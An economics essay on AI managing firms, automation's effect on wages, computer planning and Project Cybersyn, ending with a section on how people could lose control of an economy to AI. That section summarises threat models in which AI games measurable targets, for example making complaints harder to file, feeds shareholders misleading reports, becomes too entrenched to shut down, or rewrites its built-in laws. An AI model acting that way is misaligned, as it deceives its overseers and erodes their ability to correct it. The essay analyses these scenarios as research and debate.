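For the workers, the difference between this software and an AI boss may be small. A driver whose trips, pay and ratings all come from an app is in some ways more closely managed by a machine than the clerk who ignores Luna. A 2024 European Union directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human being to make any decision to dismiss a platform worker or close the worker's account. The rule can't guarantee that this person will do more than approve what the software recommends.

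AI seems more likely to spread through management as existing firms delegate decisions to it than through companies with no human managers. A firm can hand over one kind of decision at a time, starting with those where mistakes do little harm and results come quickly, and take the decision back if things go badly. Even after Claudius's first, unprofitable phase, Anthropic thought AI middle managers were plausible fairly soon, because they would only have to match people's performance at a lower cost in some cases. Leavitt and Whisler's prediction about middle managers might then come true, several decades later than they expected.

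### A trial that would settle it

A better test would start with businesses that already work. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reports that Skyfall AI plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. That avoids judging the AI by a shop that might have failed under any manager. But with only one company, Skyfall won't be able to tell good management from luck.

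A chain with several hundred similar shops could run a much better test. It would assign AI managers to half of them at random, leave human managers in the rest, and give both groups the same budgets and powers for at least two years. It would charge the AI-run shops for running the models and for every hour people spent helping them. It would also arrange for some customers and suppliers to secretly try to cheat managers in both groups. Besides profit, the chain would record broken laws, staff departures and lost customers, so that no manager could score well by raising profit in ways that damaged the business.

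A chain testing AI managers would need many shops to measure their effect reliably. Suppose profit margins at similar shops have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and AI managers change the average margin by 3 points. The chain would need about 175 shops in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, whereas MMM-Bench had five businesses per model.

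If the AI-run shops did at least as well with little human help, it would be hard to deny that machines can manage an established small business. Clearly worse results would count against the models in the trial, but newer ones would probably be available before it ended. Neither result would show whether a machine could run a large corporation. There are too few similar corporations to compare, and their most important decisions, such as whether to merge with a rival, may come up only once a decade.

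## Work and income if machines can do everything

A machine that could manage a company could probably do most of the other jobs in it too. Economists usually answer worries about job losses by saying that earlier machines also took people's jobs, and that growing economies created new ones. In 1984 Nils Nilsson, who directed the AI centre at the research institute SRI International, argued in "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income" that AI might be different.

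### New work without new jobs

Nilsson started from the strong hypothesis that AI can do anything people can do, and wrote that many AI scientists expected this to come true within fifty years at most. When tractors replaced farm workers, factories and offices still needed people, because a tractor can't assemble a radio or answer a letter. If Nilsson's hypothesis is right, a new industry can use machines from the start, so AI could create a lot of new work without creating jobs. He accepted that employers might keep people on for economic or political reasons, but machines were getting cheaper and people more expensive.

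Nilsson thought people should welcome machines that can do everything, since most would rather do something other than their present jobs. They worry because they need the pay and because they depend on work for their self-respect. To address the worry about pay, he proposed separating income from employment.

*Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983) included an earlier paper by Nilsson on the subject and one by Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex. Boden wasn't sure that enough new jobs would appear, because AI could apply to every job that doesn't need personal human contact. She expected society to need new ways of sharing out work and income, with "income not necessarily being closely linked to jobs".

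### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief expected computers to reduce the need for human workers, much as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the need for horses on farms. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

Leontief's forecast with his colleague Faye Duchin was much milder. They used an input-output model, a table of how much each industry needs from every other, to compare an American economy that kept its existing technology with one that automated quickly. They found that over twenty years automation would reduce the labour needed to produce the same goods by about 10 per cent. That is about half a per cent a year, well below the usual growth in output per worker. According to a summary by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, their 1986 book concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment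 by 2000, provided the economy managed the transition well.

In 2000, American unemployment was about 4 per cent, and over 30 million more people had jobs than in 1984. These figures fit the forecast, but they don't test the comparison with horses, because the computers of 2000 could do only a small part of what people do.

### Simon's answer

Simon had been arguing with pessimists since the 1960s. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that American unemployment was below 4 per cent after half a century of rapid technological progress. He concluded that economic institutions, rather than technology, determine how many people have jobs. He also expected average incomes to double every twenty years, reaching $112,000 in 2046, and was confident people would find reasonable ways to spend the money.

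His main theoretical argument was comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or inspect 2 buildings in an hour, and a person can write one report or inspect one building. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to inspect one building it could write 50 reports, while the person could write only one. So the person should inspect buildings and the machine should write reports.

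This gives the person a job but doesn't determine the pay. The machine could do an inspection in half an hour, so nobody will pay the inspector more per inspection than half an hour of machine time costs. If machine time costs $60 an hour, the inspector can earn up to $30 an hour. If it falls to $2, the inspector can earn at most $1. Simon admitted that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. A horse can still pull a plough, but its work is no longer worth the cost of its feed.

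Simon thought the comparison with horses was misleading because breeders produced fewer horses when farmers wanted fewer. The supply of people doesn't adjust like that, so if demand for their work falls, either their wages have to fall or some people will be out of work.

### The equation

Simon also had an argument that technical progress normally raises wages, which he made in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). The economist Joshua Gans explains it on the blog Digitopoly (2019). Imagine an economy with a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital to make more. Each unit of output takes *a* units of labour at a wage *w*, and *b* units of capital. Anyone who borrows capital has to pay it back with interest at a rate *r*. Competition eliminates profits, so the costs add up to the price of the good, which is 1:

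wa + (1 + r)b = 1

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and interest is 5 per cent, capital costs 0.525. That leaves 0.475 for half a unit of labour, so the wage is 0.95. If a better method needs only 0.4 units of capital and interest stays at 5 per cent, the wage rises to 1.16. If it saves labour instead, so that *a* falls to 0.4, the wage rises to about 1.19. Workers get the entire gain in both cases because lenders still get only 5 per cent.

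Simon concluded that with a constant interest rate, "an advance in technology can only produce a rising level of real wages". The one exception he allowed was a new method that saved labour by using so much more capital that capital became scarce and interest rates rose sharply. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning independently rediscovered the main result in 2019, in a more general model with many goods.

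It is reasonable to assume a constant interest rate as long as production needs people. If the return on capital rises above 5 per cent, people save more and businesses get more capital. They then compete for the same number of workers, which raises wages and brings the return back down.

Now add a fully automated method that needs 0.9 units of capital and no labour. At 5 per cent interest it costs only 0.945, so businesses using it would make a profit. They compete for capital until the profit disappears, which happens when the return reaches 11.1 per cent. Businesses that employ people have to pay the same for their capital, so they have less left for wages:

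| Capital the automated method needs per unit of output | Return on capital | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| No automated method | 5% | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 66.7% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, half a unit of capital produces as much alone as it does with a worker, so the worker adds nothing.

More saving no longer lowers the return on capital. However much capital there is, another 0.9 units produces another unit of output without a worker, so the return stays at 11.1 per cent. Simon's conclusion depends on a constant interest rate, and full automation removes the process that keeps it constant.

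Workers also get a shrinking share of a growing economy. Suppose there are 100 units of labour and 100 units of capital. Without the automated method, wages come to 95 and interest to 5. With the method that needs 0.9 units, wages come to about 89 and interest to about 11. If a production cycle lasts a year and owners reinvest all their interest, they will have 100 times as much capital after about 44 years. Interest will then be about 1,111 a year, while wages will still be about 89, or 7 per cent of the total.

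The table leaves out the possibility that AI might also make workers more productive, which could help them. With the automated method at 0.9, tools that halved the labour needed for a unit of output would double the wage to 1.78. At 0.6, workers would have to become nearly three times as productive to bring the wage back to 0.95. At 0.5, no productivity gain would raise the wage above zero.

### What current economics adds

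Most recent models are about automating only some tasks, which leaves workers with better prospects. In *The Race Between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) describe automation taking tasks away from people while new tasks are created at which people have a comparative advantage. This is the usual explanation for why earlier machines didn't cause permanent mass unemployment. But Nilsson's hypothesis challenges the idea that people will have a comparative advantage at new tasks, and even in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, machines end up doing every task if capital is cheap enough relative to wages.

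Partial automation can raise wages even when workers' share of output falls. In a simple textbook formula, output per worker is k^(1−s) and the wage is *s* times that, where *s* is workers' share of output and *k* is the units of capital per worker. With 20 units of capital per worker, the wage is about 2.0 when workers get 60 per cent of output, 2.5 when they get a third, and 1.5 when they get a tenth. As automation reduces workers' share, the wage therefore rises at first and then falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all still in the phase where wages rise. They attribute 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in workers' share.

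The result also depends on whether AI works with people or in place of them. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation always raises output per worker, but wages rise only if AI complements labour.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the American economy up to 2030. They agree with Simon that workers get the gains in the long run in standard models, where new machines are always available at the usual return. By 2030, though, businesses won't have had time to build all the machines they want, so owners of capital get some of the gains.

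Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios without saying how likely each is. AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6 per cent in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in the substantial one and 32 per cent in the extreme one. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as management and office jobs, are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Wages in other occupations are 34 per cent higher, because cheap office work makes builders and electricians more valuable. Workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The economy is 32 per cent larger than it would be without AI, so the workers' share equals 59.4 per cent of what national income would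 otherwise have been. Workers as a whole would therefore earn about 1 per cent less than without AI, and capital would get all of the extra income. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could take away the builders' and electricians' advantage.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers, controlling robots where necessary, can do all valuable work, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which doesn't. Computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. People can still work alongside them or do supplementary jobs, but nobody can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers. The share of national income that goes to wages falls towards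 zero.

Restrepo argues that no bottleneck work would be left entirely to people, although comparative advantage might seem to imply that some would, because the number of people is fixed. If only people could produce energy, for example, the economy would soon have far too little energy for everything else that computers were producing, so computers would have to produce energy too. Even in the theory of international trade, a very large country trading with a small one may go on making both goods.

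Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages would be higher than before this kind of AI existed, whereas in Simon's equation they can fall to zero. Restrepo assumes that people can work without computers, so at worst they could keep working for each other as they do now. In Simon's equation, people need capital to work, and the machines' owners can outbid them for it. Real workers need land and energy, which data centres also need, so their wages are less safe than Restrepo's result suggests.

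In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith argues that people might keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. A shortage of chips could do this, as could laws restricting how much land and energy data centres can use. In the inspection example, such limits would keep machine time at $60 an hour instead of $2. Smith's conclusion is more hopeful than Restrepo's because Restrepo assumes that no such limit lasts.

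Nobody knows how high the ceiling on wages would be. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴. At Epoch AI's chip price for the end of 2025, hardware in Restrepo's range would cost between about $114,000 and $11.4 million. If it lasted five years and ran day and night, the chips needed to replace a person working 2,000 hours a year would cost between $5,200 and $520,000 a year, or $52 with Moravec's estimate, plus electricity. If speed per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the $520,000 would fall to $50,000 in about six years.

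Boden's exception for jobs that need human contact may matter more than Restrepo thinks, because people sometimes want a human being for their own sake. For example, they still watch grandmasters who would lose to Stockfish. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI as good as a team of the world's best, and many people might not. But if people always spent at least 5 per cent of their income on things that only other people could provide, workers' share of income could never fall below 5 per cent. In an American economy 12 times its present size, 5 per cent would equal everything American workers earn today.

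### Sharing the machines' income

If most income goes to the owners of machines, one remedy is to make more people owners. Nilsson reviewed several schemes for spreading income more widely. The lawyer Louis Kelso wanted companies to borrow money to buy shares for their employees and repay the loans from profits. James Albus, a roboticist at the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed a National Mutual Fund that would borrow from the central bank, invest in automated industry and pay a dividend to every adult. Leontief favoured shorter working hours, with government payments to make up for lost wages.

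Shorter hours can only spread the remaining work among more people, and employee ownership doesn't help people without an employer. Albus's fund could still pay people if nobody had a job. But it would make money only if it could borrow for less than the machines earned, and private lenders would have little reason to lend at that rate if they could buy the machines themselves. This may be why Albus turned to the central bank for loans. The fund would also have to start early, because share prices would rise as soon as investors expected full automation.

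If the American economy would have produced $33 trillion in 2030 without AI, then in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario AI would raise capital's earnings that year by almost $11 trillion, or about $40,000 for each of some 270 million adults. Part of that would have to go to replacing worn-out machines, and no government would collect all of the rest, but even a third of the total would be about $13,000 per adult.

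*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a different proposal from Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy. Rather than rely on cash payments, he would maintain full employment by using the revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that workers who can choose between employers can demand better pay and conditions. His plan addresses Nilsson's point about self-respect, which a dividend doesn't. But if machines could do a carer's job for $5 an hour and the government paid a person $25 to do it, $20 of that would be a subsidy. Sperling's plan would therefore also separate much of people's income from the market value of their work.

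### The missing white-collar jobs

Korinek and colleagues write that AI has so far had relatively muted effects on the labour market. They note that this could mean the effects will stay small, or that a much larger change has only just begun.

The most discussed evidence of a larger change is *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. According to Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), RAISE US is a non-profit with more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. According to Irwin and Brown, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers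 found that the missing workers had mostly never been hired, rather than losing their jobs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average, while in the wider economy it had barely changed.

The size of the employment gap depends heavily on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, put the shortfall at about 3 million. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that a similar group of industries gained an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade up to April 2023 and has lost 19,000 a month since. If the earlier growth had continued, those industries would have had about 2.5 million more jobs by May 2026 than they did.

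The timing doesn't fit AI very well either. When the decline began in April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old and could hardly do an office job. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) makes the same point about the start of the decline. The total loss also seems to have been about 700,000 jobs in both late spring and November 2026, although AI agents improved a great deal in between. The two counts cover slightly different industries, and companies adopt new tools slowly, so this is only weak evidence against AI as the cause.

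There are several other explanations. The report's researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Two papers that Axios (2026) covered in June attribute young people's difficulties to remote work. Employers may also be cutting costs because they expect AI to make workers more productive. In that case AI would partly explain the missing jobs even if it wasn't yet doing them.

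Other measures don't show a clear break. If AI were pushing people out of whole occupations, one would expect a growing mismatch between the jobs people trained for and the jobs on offer. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs's index of this mismatch was slightly below its pre-pandemic level in May. The bank RBC argues that a structural change from AI should raise productivity growth above 3 per cent a year, as the spread of computers and the internet did. The latest annualised figure at the time of its analysis was 0.8 per cent.

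AI may be affecting pay before it affects employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations using data on what people do with Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among low-paid service workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of it may just be the end of that boom.

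### What would favour each side

Employment figures alone can't settle the dispute, because nearly everyone could have a job, as Simon expected, while wages fell towards the cost of machine time.

The return on capital would be more informative. Companies are investing heavily in AI. If Simon is right, this new capital will eventually make workers scarce, so wages will rise and the return will fall back to normal. If machines can replace people completely, the return will stay high however much companies build. A high return would be strong evidence for Nilsson only if it lasted many years, since Korinek and colleagues expect a temporary rise even when people are still needed.

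Another useful sign is who does new kinds of work. Simon's view would gain support if companies that use the best AI kept creating occupations and hiring people for them. If they entered new businesses and multiplied their sales without hiring, that would favour Nilsson. A fall in workers' share of income wouldn't be enough to count against Simon, because Autor and Kausik show that wages can rise at the same time. But his optimism would be very hard to defend if productivity grew quickly while average pay fell, and pay fell most in jobs where machine time had become cheapest.

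The dispute over the missing jobs should be easier to resolve. If high interest rates or earlier overhiring caused the loss, white-collar hiring should recover once rates have fallen and companies have shed their extra staff. If remote work caused it, young people should have just as much trouble finding remote jobs that use little AI, and much less trouble finding office jobs that use a lot of it. If AI caused it, the gap should keep widening, most of all in companies that use AI heavily, and those companies' output should keep growing without the missing workers.

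## What it would mean for AI to control an economy

Machines could do all the work in an economy without controlling it, as long as people kept the right to make decisions or could easily take it back. Horses once did most of the heavy work on American farms, while farmers decided what to plant.

### Five degrees of control

AI could control an economy to different degrees. For a supermarket chain and the farms, mills and lorries that supply its bread, the test at each degree is whether people could reverse the AI's decisions and tolerate the consequences.

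| What the AI does | In the bread supply | How people would take the decision back | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Forecasts sales and suggests how many loaves to order | Ignore the advice | Some empty shelves and stale loaves |
| Acts within limits people set | Places the orders and adjusts prices within a fixed range | Narrow the limits or switch it off | Wages for staff who still know the job |
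| Holds decision rights in firms | Picks suppliers, closes bakeries and hires managers without approval | The board dismisses it | Months of disruption while people relearn the business |
| Receives and reinvests income | Keeps the profits and buys farms, ports and data centres | The state taxes, breaks up or confiscates its property | A long legal fight, with the food supply at risk |
| Sets the goals and rules | Decides who gets bread and shapes the laws on food and property | No court or parliament could overrule it | Something like a revolution, against whoever runs the food supply |

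Companies can be unable to give up their machines even when the country as a whole could afford to. Suppose the chain sells £10 billion of food a year and keeps 3 per cent, or £300 million, as profit. If going back to human buyers raised its costs by 1 per cent of sales, it would lose a third of its profit. If it raised them by 4 per cent, the chain would lose £100 million a year, and no board would accept that while its rivals kept their machines. But a government could make every chain switch at once. Shoppers would then pay about 4 per cent more for food, which a rich country could afford.

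A machine can be expensive to remove without controlling the company that depends on it. In April 2025 a cyberattack forced the British retailer Marks & Spencer to shut down many of its systems. Staff did some of the work by hand, food ran short in some shops, and the company expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. But the software had never controlled the company, because people chose what it was for and could replace it.

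Formal rights can mislead in the other direction, by overstating human control. A director who signs every order because nobody can check the orders still has the right to refuse, but that right means little if the company couldn't cope with a refusal. Scale matters too, because an AI that owned one vending machine and reinvested the takings would be quite far down the table but would control too little of the economy to be a concern.

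### Could machines plan better than markets?

People could hand control of an economy to machines because machines would do a better job than markets. Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that very intelligent machines would become invaluable for running very large projects, such as "providing food and shelter for billions of people", but he didn't explain how they would do it. By then, economists had been arguing for 65 years about whether anyone could plan an economy.

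*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises the debate over central planning. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that unless things like factories and land were privately owned, they would have no market prices. A planner then couldn't tell whether a bakery should buy a bigger oven or hire more bakers. In the 1930s Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods were left over. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that the real difficulty was knowledge. Much of what matters is known only to people on the spot, such as which lorry is going home half empty, and nobody can collect it all in one place in time to use it.

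Lange returned to the subject in "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after his death. Critics had said that nobody could solve the thousands of equations a plan requires. Lange replied that an electronic computer could solve them in less than a second. He described the market as a pre-electronic computing device that was slow and might never reach a solution. He still saw some use for it, because some problems were too big for any computer and planners needed real sales to confirm their forecasts.

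A small input-output model shows what the computer would do. Suppose an economy makes only grain and fuel, and makes some of its fuel from grain:

| To make one unit of | Grain used | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fuel | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Households want 50 units of grain and 30 of fuel. If g is the total output of grain and f the total output of fuel, then:

g = 0.2g + 0.3f + 50

f = 0.4g + 0.1f + 30

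These equations rearrange to 0.8g − 0.3f = 50 and −0.4g + 0.9f = 30. Multiplying the first by 3 and adding the second gives 2g = 180, so g is 90 and f is about 73.3. Households get 50 of the 90 units of grain, because growing grain uses 18 and making fuel uses 22.

The same method works for any number of industries. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) gives the general solution as x = (I − A)⁻¹d. Here x is the output required, I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), A is the table of what each industry uses, and d is what households want. Lange was right about the arithmetic, and according to *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), even opponents of planning now accept that computation isn't the obstacle.

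The planner still has to get the numbers in the table. Suppose a unit of grain takes 0.5 units of fuel, not the 0.4 in the table. If the planner orders 90 units of grain and 73.3 of fuel, farms burn 45 units of fuel instead of 36, and households get 21 instead of 30. A modest error in one number has reduced their fuel by almost a third. A real economy has millions of such numbers, and they change whenever somebody finds a better way to make something.

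People also have reasons to lie about the inputs they need. A farm manager who has to meet a target is safer asking for too much fuel than too little, and Soviet managers routinely exaggerated their needs for this reason. If farms need 0.4 units of fuel per unit of grain but report 0.5, the planner orders about 95 units of grain and 86 of fuel, and sends the farms 47 units of fuel when they need only 38. A faster computer doesn't fix this, because it would still be using false figures.

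Fernández Salguero compared a planner with a market in a simulated economy of 150 industries. He measured each by a loss score that combines things like shortages, inequality and pollution, where lower is better. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with better arbitrage and hedging. But he warns that the design favoured the planner. The planner could use the table of what each industry needs, while the simulated firms didn't. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of industries had no firm, so the market failed to supply their goods. He also tested false reporting, but only one kind of exaggeration, against penalties he had chosen himself. The simulation is a useful start on a fair test, but it isn't yet evidence that planning works better.

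Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a better argument for planning, because it addresses Hayek's point about knowledge. They think AI can record much of what only local people used to know. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales data.

Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café. If a manager's knowledge can't be passed on, the manager should own the café, since owners have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If AI can pass the knowledge on, the head office should own both cafés whenever

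λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when the head office coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could get without the head office. If α is 0.2, central ownership is certainly better once coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. The formula doesn't show how large either number is in practice.

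The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could just as easily have the opposite effect. The head office of a café chain often has knowledge about things like marketing and supply chains that is hard to pass on. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that AI could give that knowledge to the owner of a single restaurant, who would then no longer need the chain. This works only if many people have access to good AI. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu worries that the companies developing AI are in the business of centralising information.

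Recording more data clearly weakens Hayek's argument, but it can't supply knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Lange himself noted that the television industry created the demand for television sets. People often find out what they want only when somebody offers it at a price. A planner could make such offers and watch what sells, but it would then be running a market.

Better planning also wouldn't determine who is in control. A machine that calculates 90 and 73.3 after people have asked for 50 and 30 is acting within limits, but if it also decides that people should have 50 and 30, it is setting the goals.

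### Chile's one computer

The most famous attempt to manage an economy by computer took place in Chile. By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the most important industrial companies, and was struggling to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help. The result was Project Cybersyn, whose history Medina tells in *Project Cybersyn*.

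Beer planned a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines, to carry daily production figures from the factories to a single mainframe computer. Software would spot unusual changes, a simulator would let officials try out policies, and an operations room would display the results. The government already owned 400 telex machines that nobody had installed.

In October 1972 thousands of lorry owners went on strike to bring down the government. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to direct fuel and raw materials to where people most needed them. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina thinks it helped the government survive. But Flores concluded that Cybersyn couldn't solve Chile's larger problems, such as runaway inflation and falling copper prices. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

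In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Medina's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that the telex network was the only useful part, and that telegrams would have done as well. The strike ended because Allende made a political deal and brought generals into his cabinet. The software took too long to process the figures to give early warnings, and the screens in the operations room showed slides that designers had drawn by hand. Cybersyn could only report that something looked wrong at a factory, and managers had to find the solution. Because it never planned anything, it is poor evidence for either side of the planning debate.

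It is better evidence about decision rights. To protect a factory's independence, Beer's design gave it time to fix a problem before the central office heard about it. In practice, the staff told both at the same time, which moved power to the centre without anyone having to change a law or win an argument. As Shalizi recounts, the safeguard may have disappeared simply because somebody walked down the hall from the telex room.

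### People as owners, voters and regulators

Many people expect machines to do the work while humans stay in charge. The law currently supports this. An AI system can't own property in any major legal system, and is somebody's property. A company can own things and sign contracts, but in Britain and Delaware its directors can't all be machines. In 2024 Utah passed a law against recognising AI as a legal person.

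There may be ways around these rules. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, commit it in its founding agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then leave. The company would own property and have no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and a legislature could close the loophole. It would be easier for a rich person to let an AI manage everything they own and never interfere, which no law prevents.

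Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, imagined an economy of fully automated companies that people still control. The companies would own property, but they would need human customers, and their biggest expense would be taxes set by human voters, since robots could not vote. People would live on a state pension, with the retirement age falling gradually towards birth. Moravec also wanted to build company law into the machines' motives, so they would have no desire to cheat, and to make law-abiding companies act together against any that broke the rules.

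His plan assumes that voters can still get laws passed and enforced against the companies that supply everything they need. It also leaves open which people would be in charge. The owners of an AI company, its customers and the general public may want quite different things. Anthropic's plan for going public, filed in October 2026, shows how few people can control a leading AI company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the main types of share:

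| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | A single share with 50.1 per cent on almost everything shareholders decide |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

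The founders can give away nearly all their wealth without losing the F share's votes. If a majority of them can't agree how to use those votes, the votes split the same way as those of the public's shares. The F share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank.

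The trust's power is harder to judge than the table suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before the filing. The trust elected four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. The trust's three remaining directors therefore couldn't outvote the other three, who included the chief executive.

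Public investors have much less say, although Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its November share sales, by the company's own estimate in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If they dislike how Anthropic uses AI, they can sell their shares, but that doesn't reverse any decision.

Claude has no shares and elects no directors, so by the reversal test people control Anthropic. But they may not feel free to use that control. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company's main plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The founders could vote to stop, just as the supermarket's board could vote to bring back human buyers, but in both cases competitors would carry on. This is an argument for giving governments a role, since they can bind all competitors at once.

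### Losing control without a seizure

People might also lose control even if no machine tries to take it. Moravec, for example, expected automated companies to move their research into space to escape taxes and restrictions on Earth. If a parent company failed, its branch in space would be left with no owner or customers, and it could gradually rewrite the laws built into it. Moravec hoped such machines would behave decently because a good reputation is useful, but he didn't claim that people could force them to.

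The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a less exotic route in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". Machines get better at whatever people can measure, and a person's wealth on paper is easier to measure than their real control over resources. An AI rewarded for bread sales and customer satisfaction, for example, might make bread more habit-forming and complaints harder to file. People could notice and add a new target, but the AI would find the easiest way to meet that one too. Over time, the economy would depend more on the targets and less on what people care about.

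In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told a story about a "production web". Companies automate their management because machines decide faster. Automated mines sell to automated factories, which sell to other automated companies. Shareholders receive excellent reports but can't tell what the companies are actually doing. By the time people are sure the companies aren't serving them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and the companies are using up things people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch thought fixing one company wouldn't help, because another would take over its business.

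Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned such stories into a general argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff.
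3. AI will be able to replace people in most of these roles, and competition will push organisations to let it.
4. Organisations that don't need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others. For example, rich automated companies can lobby for laws that favour automation.
6. Unless people deliberately stop this, they could permanently lose nearly all their influence.

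Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may be richer than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic things such as food. For instance, if a field earned more under solar panels for a data centre than under wheat, people without much money could become unable to afford bread.

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts the economic part of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he grants that people may stop earning wages but argues that they will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have good AI invest it for them. Governments can tax anything AI systems do earn. He therefore expects a small group of people to end up with power. He considers this a serious danger, but a different one from the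 danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A calculation shows how much depends on ownership and tax. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all capital and AI systems own 1 per cent. All capital earns 10 per cent a year, people spend half of what they earn, and AI systems reinvest everything. People's capital then grows by 5 per cent a year and AI systems' by 10 per cent, so AI systems catch up after about 99 years. If the return is 50 per cent, as it might be under full automation, they catch up in about 25. But they can't begin to catch up if they aren't allowed to own capital, and a tax that takes half their profits would stop their capital from growing faster than people's. Davidson is right that the outcome isn't automatic, because it depends on people keeping control of the tax laws.

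Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn more if they disappear, as a worker who loses their savings can. Defenders also say that a title can outlast the power that went with it. Britain's tax agency is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends the taxes it collects.

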